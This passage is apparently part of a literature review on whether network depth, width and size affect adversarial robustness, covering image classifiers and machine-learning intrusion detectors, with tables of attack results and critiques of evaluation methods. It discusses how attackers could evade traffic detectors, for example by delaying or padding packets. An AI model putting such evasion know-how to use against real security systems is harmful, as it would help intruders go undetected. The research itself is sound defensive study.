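AlexNet and this version of ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, so the difference between them isn't due to size. It may not be due to depth either, because AlexNet also uses much larger filters in its first layers, has no skip connections, and classifies 57% of images correctly, compared with 78% for ResNet-152. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, where the designs are more alike, Su and colleagues found that deeper models were slightly more robust to L∞ perturbations. But the deeper models also tend to have more parameters (26 million in ResNet-50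 and 61 million in ResNet-152). Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of family matters more than size.

Su and colleagues list layer counts of 128, 160 and 224 for the three MobileNets, but these numbers are the widths of the input images in pixels. A plot of their results against depth would be inaccurate unless it left out these models or corrected their layer counts.

The difference in attacks could explain why the two studies rank AlexNet so differently. If the gradient changes on the way to the boundary, moving in a fixed direction takes an unnecessarily long route, and gradients tend to change faster in deeper networks. Rozsa and colleagues may therefore have overestimated the distance to the boundary most for the ResNets. When Su and colleagues tried to force a chosen wrong class, a single FGSM step succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, while ten smaller steps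 worked very well on all the models.

### Changing width and checking the attacks

In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that failed attacks explained the contradictory claims about network size. Some earlier studies had found larger networks more robust, but they relied on the PGD attack without checking that it had worked.

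The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each family had ten versions, which had the same number of layers and differed only in width, ranging from under-parameterized to over-parameterized. An over-parameterized network has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data perfectly.

The training procedure was also the same within each family. Every network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Gupta and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images and kept the version of each network from the epoch with the highest accuracy on those images.

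They then attacked 1,000 test images at increasing budgets and plotted each network's error rate against the budget. In all three families, the widest networks had clearly lower error rates than the narrow ones under PGD with an L2 budget. The trend was the same for attacks with an L∞ budget and for AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues also checked for attack failure using the six indicators developed by Pintor and colleagues, and none was triggered.

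Clean accuracy explains at most part of this advantage. The error rates include images that a network misclassifies without any attack, and wider networks made fewer of these mistakes. But Gupta and colleagues report that extra width kept improving robustness even when it no longer improved clean accuracy.

Known attack failures therefore do not explain why wider networks did better in these experiments. But Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the studies that found large networks less robust, so those results still need an explanation.

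The study does not show whether depth affects robustness, because it did not vary depth within any of its three network families. Depth differed between the families, but so did architecture and, in one case, dataset. The evidence therefore does not support reading "over-parameterized networks are more robust" as a claim that deeper networks are more robust.

Gupta and colleagues also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant in two ways. The upper estimate, the product of the layers' constants, did not meaningfully decrease as the networks became wider, even though their robustness improved, so it was again too loose to be informative.

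For the lower estimate, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 to each test image 100 times. At each resulting point, they computed the gradient of the difference between every pair of class scores and kept the steepest slope. In the fully connected and residual families, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower values of this estimate. They do not report the same pattern for the convolutional networks.

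The lower estimate measures slopes near real images, where attacks take place, but a steeper slope may exist at unsampled points. It also does not account for the margin.

### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Fawzi and colleagues and Su and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary, Kent measured how much the output changed, and Gupta and colleagues counted errors at fixed budgets. Such measures can diverge widely. When Su and colleagues required the wrong class to win by a fixed margin of 40 in the logits, attacks on one MobileNet almost never succeeded because its logits covered a smaller range, yet it was one of the most vulnerable models when measured by distance.

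Rankings can also depend on the perturbation budget. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested 6,466 small architectures and found that the size of the output's gradient predicted their ranking well for small perturbations but not for larger ones. Kent's ratio is a similar measure of local sensitivity, so it may have the same limitation.

Differences in clean accuracy are also a problem because there is no neutral way to handle them. Attacking only correctly classified images removes ordinary mistakes from the count, but the remaining images may have wider margins in the more accurate network. Fawzi and colleagues avoided this by matching error rates, which meant stopping some networks' training early. In Kent's experiments, accuracy and susceptibility both rose with depth, but accuracy rose more slowly.

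These choices may also explain why width affected robustness in Gupta and colleagues' experiments but had hardly any effect in those of Fawzi and colleagues or Kent. Gupta's team started with networks too small to fit the training data and counted every error. Kent's narrowest networks already had 32 channels, and Kent attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly.

No study has yet combined the strongest attacks with the best control of depth. Gupta and colleagues checked their attacks thoroughly but varied only width. Kent's networks allow a comparison of depths at roughly equal size, but only under a five-step attack. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the depth of undefended image classifiers at a fixed parameter count and tested them with AutoAttack or an equally strong method. Recent work on depth mostly concerns network traffic, as in *A No-Defense Defense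 Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) and *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The latter includes a comparison on MNIST.

### How much architecture can do without a defence

Architecture can noticeably affect robustness when perturbations are very small. Among Jung and colleagues' networks with the same parameter count, mean robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%. These networks share an overall layout but differ in how each repeated block combines convolutions, pooling and skip connections, so the comparison does not isolate depth. The averages include perturbation budgets as small as 0.1/255, so they do not mean that an undefended network can keep 41% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255.

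Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, searched for an architecture that would be robust without adversarial training. They started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search, and repeatedly made altered copies by adding, removing or reconnecting layers. They trained each copy normally on CIFAR-10 and scored it on a combination of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under FGSM. They chose FGSM partly because a stronger attack would have reduced almost every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. They also had to penalise networks that were robust only because they gave nearly every image the same label.

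After longer training, the best network did better than NSGA-Net under FGSM, but 20-step PGD defeated both. The figures for performance under attack are percentages of the images each network originally classified correctly.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, L∞ 8/255 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | PGD, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 95.6% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| NERO-Net | 93.5% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 8.7% |

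Valentim and colleagues say that calling NERO-Net robust would be misleading. Its advantage over NSGA-Net under FGSM did not hold consistently when they trained both networks adversarially. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, NERO-Net kept 40.4% of its correct answers and NSGA-Net kept 47.1%. Under a reduced version of AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, NERO-Net kept 71.0% and NSGA-Net kept 60.8%. NERO-Net also has about eight times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how its layers are arranged.

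In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary in two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The normally trained network classified 95% of clean images correctly, but only 51% under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.1, 2% at 0.25 and none at 0.5. The adversarially trained network classified 91% of clean images correctly, and 86%, 80% and 65% at the same budgets. They also compared a larger architecture, a WideResNet-70, and found that the training method affected the distance much more than the architecture did.

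These figures suggest that changing depth would help much less than adversarial training. Suppose that a different number of layers doubled every image's distance to the boundary, about the same as the L∞ difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152 in Su and colleagues' formula. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would then rise from zero to 2%, while adversarial training gives the same architecture 65%.

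## The case for shallow networks in network intrusion detection

The most direct recent argument for shallow networks comes from computer security. A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Research versions often classify flows, where a flow is the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. The system summarises each flow as a list of features such as duration, number of packets and average packet size. To evade the system, an attacker changes malicious traffic so that the classifier labels it benign.

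In two drafts, from October 2025 and May 2026, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University studied how network depth affects evasion. They conclude that deeper detectors are easier to evade, and in the second draft they propose a shallow network as a substitute for adversarial training.

### Five networks under a one-step attack

*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* trained five fully connected networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of benign and malicious traffic from a simulated company network. Each flow had 78 features, and the numerical ones were standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The paper attacked the networks using FGSM with L∞ budgets of up to 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation per feature. The table shows recall, the share of malicious flows that each network detected.

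| Hidden layers | Units in each | Parameters | Recall, ε = 0.06 | Recall, ε = 0.08 | Recall, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5,121 | 99.8% | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 64, 128 | 13,505 | 97.8% | 88.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 64, 128, 128 | 30,017 | 95.6% | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 64, 128, 512, 128 | 145,217 | 95.4% | 53.9% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 153,409 | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, all five networks detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows, so the extra layers brought no benefit to offset the loss under attack. The damage looks smaller when measured by overall accuracy, which at ε = 0.1 was 93.9% for the shallowest network and 80.0% for the deepest. But only a fifth of the test flows were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 80%.

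On MNIST, by contrast, the shallowest of the networks with the same hidden layers did worst at ε = 0.1. Accuracy was 35.3% with one hidden layer, then 42.5%, 47.9%, 50.1% and 45.1% as depth increased. At ε = 0.04, the shallowest network was slightly ahead of the deepest, with 76.4% against 73.4%. This reversal may reflect FGSM's weakness against fast-changing gradients more than a strength of deep networks. An iterative attack could have tested this, but the MNIST experiment used only FGSM. The networks' clean accuracy, between 87% and 91%, was also low for MNIST, where a network with one hidden layer of 64 units normally reaches about 97%.

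### A recipe for an undefended detector

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* extends the traffic experiment to about 2,200 configurations. elShehaby and Matrawy used the same hidden layers but also varied the number of features from 12 to 123, the activation function, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They attacked each network with FGSM, BIM and PGD.

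The average attack success rate rose with depth under all three attacks and at every budget. It also rose as the number of features grew from 30 to 123. ReLU networks were harder to fool than networks with tanh or ELU, two smoother activation functions, while dropout made little difference.

Cutting features helped only up to a point. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, attacks succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30. The 12-feature networks were also worse at detecting unaltered attacks, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with at least 0.995 for the others. To explain the higher attack success, elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a network relies on a dozen important features, changing any of them affects its prediction.

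Their recommended detector has one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, uses about 30 features and has no defence. At ε = 0.5, attacks on it succeeded less than 30% of the time. They compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four and five hidden layers and used all 123 features. Attacks on the ReLU versions succeeded more than 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, and attacks on the tanh and ELU versions almost always succeeded.

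### How much the depth trend shows

The explanation in both drafts is that extra layers make the decision boundary more convoluted, which gives an attacker more ways to cross it. A shallow network with few input features offers little to exploit, and each added layer makes it much more complex relative to its input. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, depth matters less on images because even a shallow network has so many inputs that it is already vulnerable.

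Some of the evidence supports the case for shallow networks. Attacks on the deep networks succeeded, which proves that these networks are easy to fool at the attack budgets tested. Clean detection was almost equal across depths once the networks had 30 features, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the trend. Iterative attacks generally did better than FGSM, as expected when gradients are usable. The 2026 experiments also varied depth while holding the number of features fixed.

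The proposed mechanism is less well supported, because neither draft measures the shape of the decision boundary or its distance from the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result on input size could help explain why MNIST networks are easier to attack than traffic networks, but depth plays no role in that result, so it does not explain why depth should matter more for traffic.

Capacity is another possible cause, since the number of parameters rises thirtyfold from the shallowest traffic network to the deepest. On MNIST it rises only fourfold, from about 51,000 to 199,000, because the first layer is already large. The contrast between traffic and images might therefore come from capacity instead of depth.

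Parameter count alone doesn't explain the traffic results either. Going from three hidden layers to four multiplies the parameters by almost five, yet recall at ε = 0.1 rises slightly. Going from four to five adds only 6% to the parameter count, but recall falls from 32.5% to zero. The 2025 table has one figure for each network and budget, so it doesn't show how much recall would vary if the same network were retrained from different initial weights.

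### The comparison with adversarial training

The recommended detector differs from the adversarially trained networks in depth, number of features, training method and size (about 2,000 parameters versus about 150,000). If the shallow detector is harder to fool, any of these differences could be the reason.

The number of features matters because the L∞ budget applies to each feature separately. At ε = 0.5, the longest possible perturbation has an L2 length of 2.7 with 30 features and 5.5 with 123, so the attacker of the larger networks could move the input twice as far. Some of the 123 features are one-hot, which means a category such as the destination's region is stored as a row of zeros with a single one. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move every zero and every one to 0.5, which erases the category, so no training method could teach a network to use it under such an attack.

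The 2026 draft also omits its adversarial training settings. Without the perturbation budget used in training, readers cannot tell whether the deep networks were trained on perturbations as large as 0.5. If they were trained at 0.1, their failure at 0.5 would be weak evidence against adversarial training as a method.

A fairer comparison would train detectors of each depth with and without adversarial examples, once on 30 features and once on 123. This would show whether the undefended shallow detector still beats a deep one with the same 30 features, and whether adversarial training improves the shallow detector further.

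The success rates are also hard to interpret. The security risk is that malicious flows pass as benign, but elShehaby and Matrawy define the success rate over all adversarial examples and don't specify that these were made only from malicious flows. The clean scores imply that about 6% of the test flows were malicious. If the attack covered the whole test set, it could get every malicious flow past the detector and still have a success rate of only 6%, provided that every benign flow was still classified correctly. A rate below 30% would then be compatible with complete evasion. Recall under attack, which the 2025 experiment reported, avoids this problem.

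### What the confidence drop implies

The 2026 experiments also measured how far each attack reduced the predicted probability of the correct class. The median drop was large in the shallowest network and very small in the deepest. Because attacks on deep networks also succeeded at a high rate, elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that these networks make confident mistakes.

Under the paper's own definition, however, a confident mistake produces a large drop. In a two-class detector, changing the prediction takes the probability of the correct class below 0.5, so a probability that started at 0.99 falls by more than 0.49. A very small median drop therefore means that most examples did not change class, unless the network was barely confident to begin with. The conclusion would make sense if the paper had measured the probability of whichever class the network predicted, because that can be close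 to 1 both before and after the attack.

Saturation could explain why the median drop is small even though a substantial minority of attacks succeed. Suppose the network gives the correct class a logit of 20.7, or a probability of about 0.999999999. An attack that lowers the logit to 9.2 removes more than half the margin but leaves the probability at 0.9999. In 32-bit arithmetic, the original probability also rounds to 1, so FGSM and BIM might not move the input at all, and PGD would depend on its random start to escape.

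Saturation of this kind would strengthen the case for shallow networks, because masking in the deep networks would make the measured difference in robustness smaller than the true one. But it would also make the measured success rates unreliable, and shallow networks could be affected too. Even after standardisation, the traffic features in the 2025 draft spread over a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, and such values can produce very large logits at any depth.

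The large drop in the shallowest network's confidence suggests that its low attack success rate may not hold. An attack that lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60 fails, but it reduces the logit from 4.6 to 0.4, which removes 91% of the margin. A slightly stronger attack or a slightly larger budget would succeed. In the 2025 figures, for example, the one-layer network's recall fell from 93.3% to 70.0% as ε increased from 0.08 to 0.1.

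### ReLU and gradient masking

In the 2026 draft, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A ReLU unit has a slope of zero when its input is negative, and they argue that these zeros interrupt the gradient and leave the attacker with fewer directions to follow. They count this as a benefit, but if they are right, this part of the detector's robustness is only apparent.

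ReLU's advantage could be real and have a cause other than zero gradients misleading attackers. A ReLU unit that is switched off outputs zero, and a small enough change to the input leaves it at zero, so its zero slope is correct. That slope misleads an attacker only if the perturbation is large enough to switch the unit on. Tanh and ELU also shrink gradients, with slopes of 0.01 and 0.05 respectively at an input of −3.

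Transferred perturbations would help separate these possibilities. If perturbations computed on the tanh or ELU network fool the ReLU network more often than perturbations computed on the ReLU network itself, gradient masking is making the ReLU network look more robust than it is. The recommended detector combines ReLU with a single layer, so the same test would show how much of the low attack success rate against it comes from masking.

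### What an attacker can change in real traffic

FGSM and PGD change features directly, but a real attacker can only send different packets. An earlier paper, *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024), scores features by how easily an attacker could change them without breaking the connection or the attack. The score is the geometric mean of five numbers between 0 and 1, which reflect whether the feature is essential to the connection, how many values it can take, how many other features it is tied to, whether the attacker can reach it, and whether changing it means altering the whole flow. If any of the five numbers is zero, the score is zero.

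In the improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which the 2026 experiments also used, 31 of 88 features were highly changeable, 19 were moderately changeable and 38 could not be changed. An attacker can delay or pad packets, but changing the destination address would send the attack to the wrong machine. The attacker also has little control over the size of the server's replies. Other features depend on each other, so an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening all the gaps between its packets.

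An L∞ budget is too generous for some features and too strict for others. FGSM shifts every feature by the same amount, including those an attacker cannot change. An attacker does not need to keep changes to the other features small, because malicious traffic has to work but does not have to look like the original to a human.

The 2025 draft's defence of feature-space tests is that any change to the packets eventually becomes a change to the features. A network that resisted every feature change within a budget would also resist every realistic one. But a ranking of networks under one feature-space attack may not hold under realistic attacks. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared attacks that respect the relationships between features with attacks that ignore them, on five kinds of tabular data including botnet traffic. For networks without adversarial training, robustness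 to one kind of attack was unrelated to robustness to the other.

Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, looked for evasive traffic under more realistic limits. Their simulated attacker could only increase features of its own packets, by delaying them, padding them or switching on harmless flags. Delaying packets was by far the most effective method against a detector of SQL injection, an attack on databases. Padding required much larger changes, and flags alone never worked. A detector's resistance to longer delays may therefore matter more than its resistance to small changes in every feature.

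In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy identify three potentially practical approaches for an outsider: making random changes, learning about the detector's decisions through a side channel, and training a substitute model on similar data. None of these uses the detector's gradient, which outsiders can rarely access. The 2026 draft counts this limited access in favour of the shallow detector, since a network that resists an attacker with full access should do even better against a weaker one.

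That reasoning holds only if the attack with full access was close to the worst case. If the detector resists that attack because of gradient masking, the masking doesn't hinder an attacker who never uses the detector's gradient. Substitute models can work well on this kind of data. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) reports that an attacker on tabular models needs only a substitute and data from the same distribution, not the target's architecture or training data.

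### Independent evidence from security data

An older study of Android malware, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016), varied depth with almost no change in the number of parameters. It described each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission, so a first layer of 200 units has about 109 million weights. Each further layer of 200 units adds only 40,200 parameters, or 0.04%.

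Their attack used the gradient to choose which features to add to a malicious app, one at a time, up to a limit of 20. To keep the app working, it added only entries in the file that declares the app's components and permissions. The table gives results for networks trained with 40% malware in each batch. The last column combines the attack's success rate with the share of malware that each network missed before the attack.

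| Hidden layers of 200 units | Attack success rate | Average features added | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 11.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 14.8 | 33% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 13.1 | 26% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 14.6 | 32% |

In Grosse and colleagues' malware study, the network with one hidden layer was the easiest to fool, the opposite of the result on network traffic. But this is weak evidence for depth. Attacks on networks with two hidden layers succeeded between 35% and 84% of the time, depending on the layers' widths and the share of malware in the training data. For one network with two ten-unit layers, raising that share from 40% to 50% increased the success rate from 56% to 84%. The study found no rule connecting architecture to resistance. If training choices can matter this much on traffic data too, a trend across five networks needs repeated training runs to be convincing.

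In the 2026 experiments, removing features usually made networks easier to fool. Keeping only features from the file that the attacker could edit raised the attack success rate from about 62% to as much as 99%. The budget limited how many features the attacker could change, so removing features did not shrink the attack, and each remaining feature had more influence on the result. Under an L∞ budget, removing a feature reduces the total change the attacker can make. The advice to use fewer features therefore depends on the kind of budget and on which features remain. The experiments ranked features by how well they predict the class, but predictive features are not necessarily hard for an attacker to change.

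No independent study seems to have varied depth on network traffic while checking the result with gradient-free attacks. The closest evidence on the attacks themselves comes from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tested five types of neural network on botnet traffic with 756 features and 360 rules that valid flows must satisfy. Three gradient-based attacks left the accuracy of all five on malicious flows essentially unchanged, at 95% to 98%. A gradient-free search reduced TabNet's accuracy to 0% and VIME's to 40.8%. With ten times as many search steps, VIME and RLN also fell to 0%, while the other two networks stayed robust.

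Gradient masking may not be why the gradient attacks had little success, because they also had to satisfy all the rules, and invalid flows counted as failures. Either way, an evaluation that used only gradient attacks would have rated all five networks as robust and missed the differences between them. The networks differ in design as well as depth, so the experiment cannot show which depth is best.

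Adversarial training had very uneven effects on the same data. It raised VIME's accuracy under the combined gradient and search attack from 40.8% to 94.0%, but reduced TabNet's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 0.2%. Two adversarially trained networks are therefore limited evidence that a shallow architecture can replace adversarial training.

### Tests that could settle the question

Several experiments would show whether the shallow detector's advantage is real and whether depth causes it.

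| Test | What to run | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the logits | PGD that lowers the correct class's logit directly, at every depth | The one-layer network becomes as easy to fool as the deep ones |
| Transfer | Perturbations from tanh, ELU and deeper networks, applied to the one-layer ReLU network | They succeed more often than direct attacks |
| Gradient-free search | The same search budget for every network, with and without the rules for valid traffic | The trend with depth disappears or reverses |
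| Equal parameters | One wide hidden layer against five layers, on the same 30 features | The wide shallow network is as easy to fool as the deep one |
| Equal features and training | Every depth with 30 and 123 features, each with and without adversarial training | A deep network with 30 features matches the recommended detector |

The parameter counts are easy to match. With 30 features and one output, the five-layer network has 150,337 parameters, the same number as a network with one hidden layer of 4,698 units. A smaller network with five hidden layers of 19 units has 2,129 parameters, close to the recommended detector's 2,049. Repeating each comparison over several training runs would show whether the differences are larger than chance variation.

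Exact verification could go further because it determines whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given flow. Flood and colleagues verified one property of an intrusion detector with two hidden layers and about 44,000 parameters in 41 seconds, but a network with 2.8 million parameters took five and a half hours. They stopped at four hidden layers because verification time grows exponentially with depth. They also verified that an adversarially trained detector was robust around each input at a budget of 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1. Yet its F1 score on traffic from another dataset was only 0.58, so robustness to small perturbations did not make it reliable on that traffic. Both depth studies trained and tested their traffic detectors on the same dataset.

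A single layer of 64 ReLU units should be much easier to verify than these networks, and it may be the only one that needs verifying, because the deep networks' recall under FGSM is an upper limit on their true robustness. If verification showed that the one-layer network in the 2025 experiment is guaranteed to detect more than 53.3% of malicious flows at ε = 0.1, it would prove that network more robust than all four deeper ones at that perturbation size. Verifying a sample of 1,000 malicious flows would take less than twelve hours, even at 41 seconds per flow.

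## Depth, width and size under adversarial training

Ordinarily trained image classifiers have almost no accuracy under attack at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so depth matters most among adversarially trained networks. Larger networks usually do better in this group, and several experiments favour deeper ones. But the benefit depends on where in the network the extra layers go, and training choices often have a greater effect.

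### Networks too small to learn

A network can be too small for adversarial training to work. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 channels, a fully connected layer of 64 units and an output layer. They doubled its width several times. Even the small versions could become accurate with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, they learned to give every image the same label.

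The loss function may explain this. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3, which no attack can raise. A network that distinguishes the digits, but lacks the capacity to do so robustly, will give high probabilities to wrong digits under attack. If its average loss per image then exceeds 2.3, ignoring the input would give a lower loss.

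The network in their main MNIST experiment has the same number of layers, but its hidden layers are 16 times as wide, with 32 and 64 channels and 1,024 units. After adversarial training, it kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points. After ordinary training, the same design kept 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, widening a residual network also lowered its loss on adversarial inputs.

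These experiments kept depth fixed, so they show a need for more capacity, but not for more layers. On MNIST, four layers were enough once they were wide. The 89.3% figure may be slightly too high, because every attack in that evaluation used gradients, and the gradient-free Square Attack has proved at least as strong on MNIST.

### Hundreds of layers on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using 30-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255. To test the networks, they picked a random wrong class for each image and ran PGD towards it for up to 2,000 steps.

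| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10 steps | Accuracy under 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy nearly stopped improving after 200 layers. Going from 152 layers to 338 added only 0.5 percentage points. With adversarial training, the same change added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and the gains continued up to 638 layers. Xie and Yuille suggest that adversarial images are harder to fit than clean ones, so even 152 layers are too few to fit them well. The table is consistent with this, since the deeper networks also classified more clean images correctly.

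The increase is 4.5 points for about four times as many layers, or roughly 2 points per doubling. This comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of capacity, because every added block also adds parameters. A wider ResNet-152 with as many parameters as ResNet-638 might have done just as well.

The robust accuracies are also higher than they would be if any mistake counted, because the attack has to produce one particular wrong class out of 1,000. More steps of the same attack would probably change little, since the accuracy of ResNet-638 fell by only 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps.

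For other training methods, which network looked better depended on the number of attack steps. Xie and Yuille trained one ResNet-152 on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and another on adversarial images alone. The mixture-trained network was more accurate under ten steps of PGD (56.2% against 52.5%) but much less accurate under 2,000 steps (20.9% against 39.2%).

They trace the difference to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images had quite different averages, so one set suits neither. Giving each kind of image its own normalization layers raised the mixture-trained network to 38.3% when it used the layers meant for adversarial images.

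These training choices improved robustness as much as adding many layers. Using fixed normalization averages in the last ten epochs raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 from 39.2% to 42.2%, two thirds of the gain from adding 486 layers. Halving the batch size from 4,096 images to 2,048 added another 1.1 points.

### Where the layers go

Huang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of depth under adversarial training. They started with WideResNet-34-10, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with three stages of five blocks. From one stage to the next, the image's width and height halve and the number of channels doubles, from 160 to 320 to 640. They tested all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. They trained every network with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD.

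The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It kept about 54% accuracy under attack, compared with about 52% for the standard 5-5-5 arrangement, which ranked 45th. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

The 9-7-1 network has 22.2 million parameters, about half of the standard network's 46.2 million, but it is slightly deeper, with 17 blocks instead of 15, or 38 layers instead of 34 by the usual count. A block in the last stage has four times as many channels as one in the first, and therefore 16 times as many weights. Taking four blocks out of the last stage therefore removes 29 million parameters, while putting four more in the first adds less than 2 million.

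Huang and colleagues also changed one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in each of the other two. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, and removing them from the last stage raised it. Every configuration with more than 80 million parameters has nine blocks in the last stage, which helps explain why some of these networks were less robust than some with 20 million.

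The 9-7-1 network has 38 layers, while a 1-1-3 network in the same search has 14 layers and the same number of parameters. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points. The single-stage results suggest that the 14-layer network is near the bottom of that range, which would be evidence that depth helps robustness at a fixed parameter count.

Narrowing the last stage had much the same effect as removing blocks. When Huang and colleagues kept all 15 blocks but cut that stage from 640 channels to 256, robust accuracy again rose to about 54%, with only 17 million parameters. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy. Since the gain didn't require removing any layers, the standard network's last stage seems to have too much capacity rather than too much depth.

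Removing the last stage entirely made the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one, but keeping a single block of 128 channels in that stage matched the standard network with less than a third of the parameters. None of the 25 combinations of the five best depth settings and the five best width settings did better than just narrowing the last stage.

To explain the pattern, they measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under attack. They also measured an empirical Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that PGD found around each test image, averaged over images. Shrinking the last stage made the networks more stable and lowered this constant. Shrinking either of the first two stages reduced both stability and clean accuracy.

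Huang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the Lipschitz constant does not predict this difference, because removing layers from any stage lowers the bound. They suggest that the last stage has the most direct influence on the output and can therefore cancel out the greater sensitivity of wide early stages. The measurements fit this explanation but do not test it separately.

With the channels in the proportions 10-10-4 and the depth fixed at 34 layers, they then scaled the width of the whole network.

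| Width relative to 10-10-4 | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Adding parameters still improves robust accuracy, but the gains shrink sharply. Going from 1 million to 17 million parameters adds 4.1 points, and going from 17 million to 68 million adds less than half a point.

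### What AutoAttack confirmed

Huang and colleagues scored the 125 depth configurations with only 20-step PGD. They ran AutoAttack on a smaller set of networks in which they had narrowed the last stage, so those results support their advice about width but do not test their ranking of depths.

The main comparison was between two 34-layer networks of nearly equal size. WRN-34-12 is a slightly widened version of the standard network and has 66.5 million parameters. WRN-34-R has 68.1 million parameters, with wide early stages and a narrow last stage. The table gives results for four variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART use modified loss functions, and RST adds 500,000 images to the training data.

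| Training method | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| RST | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The narrow last stage helped in every case. With standard adversarial training, which the depth search also used, the gain under AutoAttack was less than half the gain under PGD. If the 9-7-1 network's 2-point lead shrank in the same proportion, less than 1 point would remain. Part of that lead may also be luck, because chance is likely to have raised the highest of 125 scores.

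The extra images mattered far more than the arrangement of channels. WRN-34-12 scored 9 points higher with RST than with TRADES. When training stopped also mattered. With standard adversarial training, WRN-34-12's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.2% at its best point during training to 46.1% at the end.

The same experiments included two other standard designs, so we can roughly compare networks of very different depths under AutoAttack. All three networks below had standard adversarial training.

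| Network | Layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.2 million | 77.8% | 39.8% |
| WRN-34-12 | 34 | 66.5 million | 87.2% | 49.2% |
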